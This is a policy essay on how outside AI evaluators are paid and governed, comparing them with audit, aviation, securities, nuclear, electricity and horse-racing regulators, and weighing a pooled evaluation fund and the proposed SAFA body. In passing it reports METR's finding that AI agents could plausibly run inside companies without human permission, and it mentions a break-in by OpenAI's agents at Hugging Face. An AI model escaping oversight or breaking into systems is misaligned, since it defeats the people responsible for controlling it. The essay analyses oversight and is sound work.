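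The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on brokers and on companies listed on US stock markets, with the companies paying roughly in proportion to their market value. The SEC approves its budget. An audit firm therefore cannot punish the PCAOB by withholding money, and a listed company can escape the levy only by leaving the market.

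Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were subject to inspection with those who weren't. He reported in 2016 that auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat evidence that repeat checks make examiners more careful.

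Inspection has not removed the problem. PCAOB staff reported serious gaps in the evidence behind 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Those figures probably overstate the failure rate across all audits, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. They also do not show that payment by the client caused the gaps, since an auditor can be careless for other reasons.

The levy did not protect the PCAOB from influence through hiring either. The audit firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 and then obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer could similarly hire a tester who knows which secret tests are coming.

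A levy also offers little protection from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

### Boeing's own examiners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who did this at the company. The FAA still certified the aircraft.

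The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

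The survey is strong evidence that employees find it hard to act for a regulator against their employer, but it does not prove that delegation caused the crashes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the software, which the group then left out of a key report on pilot training. The group's members worked for the FAA but depended on Boeing for information.

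Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each of these employees and by banning interference with their work. Boeing still pays them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that the new arrangement had reduced opportunities for retaliation but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

Thomas's proposal for licensed safety officers at AI companies has a similar weakness. The officers could take their licences to another company, but few companies build frontier models, and all of them might prefer more accommodating officers.

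### How outside AI testers get their money

In frontier AI, the developer usually decides whether to bring in an outside examiner. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own group, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". But the EU's code of practice requires signatories to get independent evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Apart from public bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute, the outside examiners are mostly small private organisations.

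METR, which tests how well AI agents can act without human help, takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations and refuses any that come from employees of frontier developers or at their direction, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes that it must compete with the same companies for staff (Barnes), so its independence is expensive.

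By contrast, Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, generally asks developers for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned and refuses any fee that depends on the result. This is better than accepting a fee that rewards a good result, but a developer can still decide whom to hire next time.

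Apollo Research (2026) has since announced that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It is also setting up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. If a developer that Apollo tests bought these products, Apollo would have a second commercial tie to that developer. Arthur Andersen had this kind of conflict with Enron, though nothing suggests that Apollo has softened a finding.

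Indirect ties can be harder for outsiders to notice. SecureBio has one team that tests AI models for biological risks and another that works on detecting outbreaks. The outbreak team has received money from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. SecureBio keeps the two teams' leaders and budgets separate.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a donation of more than $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, partly because of its contract, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

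### Who controls what testers publish

METR's experience shows that a tester can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it had found, and it asked people not to call the work an audit.

METR's terms have improved. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop.

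The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently before agreeing to the release of its confidential information, and could remove or anonymise that information. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the project's design and some editorial decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

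METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes the report more credible. But readers cannot judge how much the omitted material would have changed their view of a particular company. If a company had dropped out silently, readers might not have known it had taken part.

### What AVERI proposes

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit institute AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute mainly aims to make such audits possible and does not intend to become the industry's auditor itself.

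*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors should get secure access to confidential information and examine a company's whole approach to safety as well as its models. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they examine, and staff should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could win business from such audits, including METR and Apollo.

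The paper also recommends a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary. Gadinis wants an independent body to write the standards first, and notes that California registered its inspectors in September 2026 before they had standards to audit against.

In other industries, regulators often worry when one client pays more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would work for frontier AI. An auditor whose only clients were four developers paying equal fees would get 25% of its fees from each. To stay below 15%, the auditor would need at least seven equal clients, so most specialist auditors would have to find work outside frontier AI.

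Brundage and colleagues say that keeping fees independent of results is not enough, because the auditor may still want the next contract. They suggest that the money could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, business customers or an industry levy instead of the audited company. They do not recommend any particular option, because evidence on how well they work is limited, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. News reports on SAFA, which plans to support outside testing, do not say how it would pay the testers.

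### A pooled fund for four developers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

Suppose four developers paid at that rate:

| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Payment into the fund | Share of the fund |
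|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million | 38% |
| B | $80 billion | $40 million | 31% |
| C | $60 billion | $30 million | 23% |
| D | $20 billion | $10 million | 8% |

The fund would have $130 million a year. It could review each developer twice a year, which would take eight reviews at $10 million each, or $80 million. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a fifth of the readings, but a fifth of eight reviews is fewer than two a year. The fund could instead have a second team check all eight reviews at $5 million each, or $40 million, leaving $10 million for administration.

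Suppose that three evaluators are qualified, and that the fund draws one at random for each review. Under the present system, an evaluator that publishes a critical report might see its chance of another $10 million contract from the same developer fall from 90% to 50%, an expected loss of $4 million. Under the fund, its chance of being drawn to review that developer next time is one in three whatever it writes, so the report costs it nothing.

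The second check also makes hiding a problem expensive. Each evaluator would expect to earn about $27 million a year from reviews. If the fund suspended an evaluator for a year after catching it hiding a finding, and the second team had an even chance of noticing, hiding a finding would cost the evaluator about $13 million on average. This assumes that the second team is honest, but with only three evaluators, each would often check a rival that would soon check it, and they might go easy on one another. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges that repeated the readings never audited those factories themselves.

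Payment into the fund would have to be compulsory, or A could leave after a bad review and take 38% of the money with it. Even with compulsory payment, the four companies could together press the fund's managers to admit lenient evaluators or adopt easier tests.

The fund would not give evaluators access to the models. A developer could still hand over a model late, limit how many questions the evaluator could ask it, or withhold the record of the model's reasoning. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an evaluator's level of access shapes its whole method. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators often have only days or weeks to work, and that developers sometimes change a model during the test. A developer could make these conditions worse for an evaluator that had embarrassed it, as it could with the UK institute.

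The evaluators would care about this because they would probably review the same developer again soon. If each developer has four reviews over the next two years, the chance that a particular one of the three evaluators is assigned to it at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. With 20 qualified evaluators, the chance falls to about 19%, and a developer's goodwill matters much less.

More money would not quickly create 20 qualified evaluators. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, $130 million would pay for about 370 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety, and many of them could get jobs with the developers. Some evaluators would also have to drop out of particular draws. If one evaluator's lead auditor still owned shares in A, A's reviews would go to the other two.

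A law could solve part of the access problem by guaranteeing the same minimum access to whichever evaluator the fund drew, for example four weeks with an unchanged model and its full reasoning. The evaluator could publish its conclusions without the developer's approval and mark every passage removed for security or trade secrets. If a developer refused access, the evaluator could report the refusal as a finding. Developers would still know more about their models than anyone else, and an evaluator might need their engineers' help to understand a strange result, but it could also report a developer that withheld that help.

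## Industry-run bodies under a public supervisor

A pooled fund needs somebody to collect the money, choose the examiners and punish companies that refuse to co-operate. Google, Hassabis and Thomas would give this kind of work to an industry-funded body under federal supervision. The United States has used supervised self-regulatory organizations (SROs) in securities for almost 90 years, and more recently in electricity and horse racing.

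### How a supervised SRO works

FINRA, the usual model for AI, works in the following way:

1. The law requires firms to join. Congress did not make this a general rule until 1983, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article. For some years before that, a broker could choose direct regulation by the SEC instead.
2. Members pay yearly charges, which depend mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA's board decides separately how to spend the money from fines, as FINRA (2026) reports, so a large fine does not simply add to the operating budget.
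3. FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and the SEC publishes it for comment before deciding whether it can take effect. For example, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) appeared five days after FINRA asked to amend its rules on share offerings and private placements.
4. Examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often.
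5. If a firm contests a charge, a panel hears the case. A FINRA hearing officer chairs it, and the other two members usually come from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm.
6. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

The SEC also inspects FINRA itself, and can rewrite its rules or remove its officers.

### The price scandal at the NASD

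In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated share dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the market where many of them traded. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, so the gap between their buying and selling prices was almost always at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250 at a gap of 25 cents, compared with $125 at a gap of one eighth.

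That May, newspapers reported the finding. Within days, dealers in the shares of Microsoft and several other large companies started quoting odd eighths, and the gap on those shares fell by almost half. The dealers' costs could not have changed so quickly, so the drop is strong evidence that the dealers had been following a shared convention.

In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had failed to investigate and enforce its rules properly, and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The NASD had neglected complaints that dealers would not honour their own quotes, while pursuing small firms whose automated orders cost the dealers money.

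This is a better-documented case of capture than most. But the dealers' influence came mainly through their places on the NASD's boards and committees, and nothing suggests that they threatened to withhold dues. The SEC had authority over the NASD throughout, and its supervision did not prevent the capture.

The SEC made the NASD accept 14 undertakings. They included substantial representation for people from outside the industry and an internal audit staff that reported to a committee with a majority of outsiders. The NASD also agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, and the dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

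### What FINRA missed and whom it punishes

The reforms did not prevent further failures. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, used a member brokerage to sell certificates of deposit from an offshore bank he owned, in a fraud of about $7 billion. A review commissioned by FINRA's board found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given the regulator credible warnings about the certificates. Its staff had doubted that the regulator had authority over the certificates.

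Bernard Madoff's fraud is a poor argument for replacing industry money with appropriations. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an NASD member firm, but his fraud was in an investment advisory business that the NASD had no power to inspect. The SEC, whose budget Congress sets, missed the fraud despite six substantial complaints.

FINRA's fines fell from about $174 million in 2016 to about $88 million in 2023, while the number of member firms fell only from about 3,800 to 3,300. Softer enforcement or better behaviour by firms could explain the drop in fines. Single cases also distort the totals, as in 2021, when a $57 million fine on Robinhood, a share-trading app, made up more than half of the year's fines.

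The disciplinary records that FINRA publishes on brokers are more informative. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied brokers who asked arbitrators to delete complaints from their records. Arbitrators granted about 70% of the requests they decided, and brokers who had won a deletion were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. So FINRA's system, under rules the SEC had approved, let many repeat offenders keep working and hid some of their history.

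It is harder to tell whether FINRA favours the firms that pay it the most. Gadinis, who wants an independent body to write AI standards, reported in a 2012 study that the SEC treated large brokerage firms more gently than small ones for similar offences. So even if FINRA did the same, its reliance on their dues would not necessarily be the reason.

In 2026 FINRA seemed open to an outside review's proposals for changing its enforcement process. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that experts expected the changes to give firms more transparency and make it easier for them to get credit for co-operating.

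### A board that may return to industry control

Public governors currently outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board by 12 to 10. FINRA reserves three of the industry seats for small firms, one for mid-size firms and three for large ones (*Election Notice*, 2026). It lets each firm vote only for candidates in its own size category, so the largest firms cannot choose the small firms' representatives. An AI body with perhaps a dozen members could hardly copy this system.

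Designating governors as "public" is also not a complete safeguard. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe concern about "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. The board would have 13 to 20 members including the chief executive, ranging from five public and seven industry governors to nine public and ten industry governors. Bureaucracy Times reports that industry could also hold majorities on the committees for finance, regulatory policy and nominations. According to FINRA, the board appoints public governors from the nominating committee's candidates, so an industry majority on that committee would largely control who represented the public.

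FINRA argues that the sale of Nasdaq removed the conflicts behind the 1996 case, that professional staff decide on enforcement, and that the SEC would still supervise FINRA. The sale does mean that the regulator no longer owns a market, but it is a weaker answer to the finding that members had influenced enforcement. The audit committee would keep its public majority.

Thomas's proposal for AI copies the board structure that FINRA now wants to replace. If Congress adopted it, the requirement for an independent majority on the board would be safer in the statute than in the body's own bylaws.

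### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a board of industry executives but a good reputation. US utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and every company that runs a US power reactor belongs to it.

About every two years, a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), including staff from other utilities, spends around two weeks at a plant. The inspectors watch people work and compare the plant with the best in the industry, a higher standard than the legal minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings confidential but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant has to face the others. The industry's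 mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

Confidentiality encourages plant staff to be candid, but it prevents the public from checking INPO's work. Campaigners once asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily.

The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. One of its cases is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for change, and the company's two top executives left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's peer pressure depended on the NRC's power to punish.

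Safety improved a great deal in these years. At a typical reactor, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. INPO's inspections missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which grew for years.

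#### Were the conditions special?

Reactor owners share liability by law. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.3 billion for an accident at someone else's plant, which gives it a strong reason to report careless operators and to accept inspection itself.

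AI developers have no such arrangement, though they share some political risk. 李 reports that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face made common standards more urgent for all three of SAFA's founders. But a developer may win customers when a rival has an accident. Congress could give frontier developers a stronger common interest by making them share the cost of a catastrophe.

Utilities also had little to lose by sharing their methods, because in 1979 most had a regional monopoly. Many reactors have since been sold to companies that compete in electricity markets, and Catherine Hausman's 2014 study found no sign that this made them less safe. Competition alone therefore need not stop a body like INPO from working. AI is a harder case because an examiner would see the model abilities and training methods that developers compete on.

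After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended an institute similar to INPO for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies guard their technology from one another and that their lobbying association should not run the institute. The industry nevertheless set up its safety centre inside that association.

After the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that had no outside inspections or penalties in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. But Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later found that plants in the programme had substantially fewer accidents. Accidents damage the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice when pollution falls slowly. If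 this pattern holds in AI, a voluntary body might reduce public incidents more than hidden risks.

### Electricity before and after compulsory rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has run both voluntary and compulsory systems of reliability standards. Utilities founded its predecessor in 1968 and wrote standards that nobody could enforce. In August 2003, overgrown trees in Ohio touched power lines, and the resulting blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from both countries found that operators had broken several of the voluntary standards.

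In 2005 Congress authorized compulsory standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and they took effect in 2007 with fines of up to $1 million a day. NERC's trustees must be independent of the industry, but utilities and other interested groups vote on draft standards. Electricity users fund the system through a charge that utilities collect, and FERC approves the budget. This funding arrangement is close to Thomas's levy on computing.

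FERC can order NERC to propose a standard, and can reject the proposal but cannot rewrite it. In March 2014, after gunmen had damaged a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules on physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

The process worked less well for cold weather. In 2011 frozen equipment caused blackouts in Texas, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection. NERC published voluntary guidance, and binding requirements followed only after a storm in February 2021, when frozen power plants and gas facilities contributed to blackouts and more than 200 people died. FERC could have ordered a standard at any time in those ten years. Thomas's plan also relies on a supervisor that sets deadlines, and it would fail in the same way if the supervisor did not set them.

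North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003, but blackouts of that size were also rare before the rules became compulsory. They are too infrequent to show how much the rules helped.

### Why a private body cannot make law alone

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which coal producers only proposed prices and a public commission set them. Courts then rarely applied the doctrine. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, says it had been "dead to both academia and the courts" before the recent cases.

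In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. People from outside the industry hold five of its nine board seats, the racing industry pays its costs, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. In November 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against the law because the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the statute, not change the policy. Within weeks Congress gave the FTC power to cancel, add to and modify the authority's rules.

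That change satisfied the courts on rulemaking, but they divided over enforcement. In July 2024 the same appeals court objected that the authority could investigate and punish people without enough FTC control. Two months later another court, in *Bill Walmsley v. FTC*, refused to block the law, reasoning that anyone who challenges a whole statute must show that it has no valid application. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider these cases. *Quasi-Governmental Prosecution After Jarkesy* (Ryan, 2026) still describes the constitutional concerns as unsettled.

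The authority's early safety record is encouraging. In 2024, tracks under its rules had 0.90 racing-related horse deaths per 1,000 starts, compared with 1.76 at other tracks. But the national death rate had been falling for more than a decade before the authority existed, and the two groups of tracks may differ in other ways.

#### The power to expel a firm

FINRA has faced a similar challenge over its attempt to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that could have put the firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, 2025). Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* explains that the third judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. FINRA had argued that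 Alpine's theory threatened dozens of other self-regulatory organisations (Bloomberg Law, 2023).

Kevin Frazier applies this reasoning to AI in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), an article for the Cato Institute. He points out that if the law required certification, a private body could shut a company out of the market by revoking its certification or blocking a release. According to the abstract of his paper on the subject, in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the case for giving private experts regulatory authority is serious but incomplete, because self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers.

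An AI overseer might need to stop a dangerous release within hours. The Alpine ruling suggests that a government official would have to review such an order before it did irreversible harm to the company. The supervisor would then need its own technical staff on call, which would reduce the savings from using a private body. To make the arrangement legally safer, the supervisor would probably also need power to rewrite the body's rules, which would give the president more influence over them.

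Fines raise a separate problem, the right to a jury trial. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people the SEC accuses of fraud have that right if it seeks civil penalties. Ryan raises similar concerns about prosecutions by FINRA, the accounting oversight board and the horse-racing authority. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but expressed doubts about FINRA's in-house trials, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

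### What SAFA has and lacks

| Body | Must firms take part? | Who controls the board? | Public power behind it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASD in the early 1990s | Yes | Industry | The SEC, which could change its rules | Dealers kept prices wide and influenced enforcement |
| FINRA | Yes | Public majority, now in question | The SEC | Mixed |
| INPO | Not by law, but the insurer requires it | Industry executives | The NRC, which can close plants | Good, with at least one serious miss |
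| NERC before 2007 | No | Independent trustees from 2001 | No agency could enforce its standards | Operators broke the rules before the 2003 blackout |
| NERC since 2007 | Yes | Independent trustees | FERC, which can demand or reject standards | Quick on physical security, slow on cold weather |
| Horse-racing authority | Yes, where the law applies | Independent majority | The FTC, which can rewrite rules | Fewer deaths, for uncertain reasons |
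| SAFA, as reported | Undecided | Leaders not chosen | None | Not yet launched |

Compulsory membership and a supervisor were not enough at the NASD. The bodies with better records also had either a board that members did not control or, at INPO, members who would pay for one another's accidents. For each of these bodies, a public agency could act when the private body did not. Six cases, counting NERC twice, cannot prove that these features made the difference, but the histories of Peach Bottom and the 2003 blackout suggest that they did.

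SAFA's founders cite FINRA as their model, but SAFA has no equivalent of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers remain unspecified. CAISI could test the same AI models, but it has no power to stop a release. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

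SAFA could still gain some of the missing features without a new law. The founders could give independent directors a majority of board seats, as NERC did while its standards were still voluntary. Insurers or large customers could require companies to meet SAFA's standards, which would make leaving expensive. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose going further, with safety specifications funded entirely by non-industry money while companies pay for shared testing equipment.

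SAFA would also have to decide whether to publish its test results. INPO can keep its ratings private because the NRC inspects the same plants and can close them. No agency has that power over frontier models, so if SAFA kept a failed test confidential, customers and legislators could not press the developer to fix the model.
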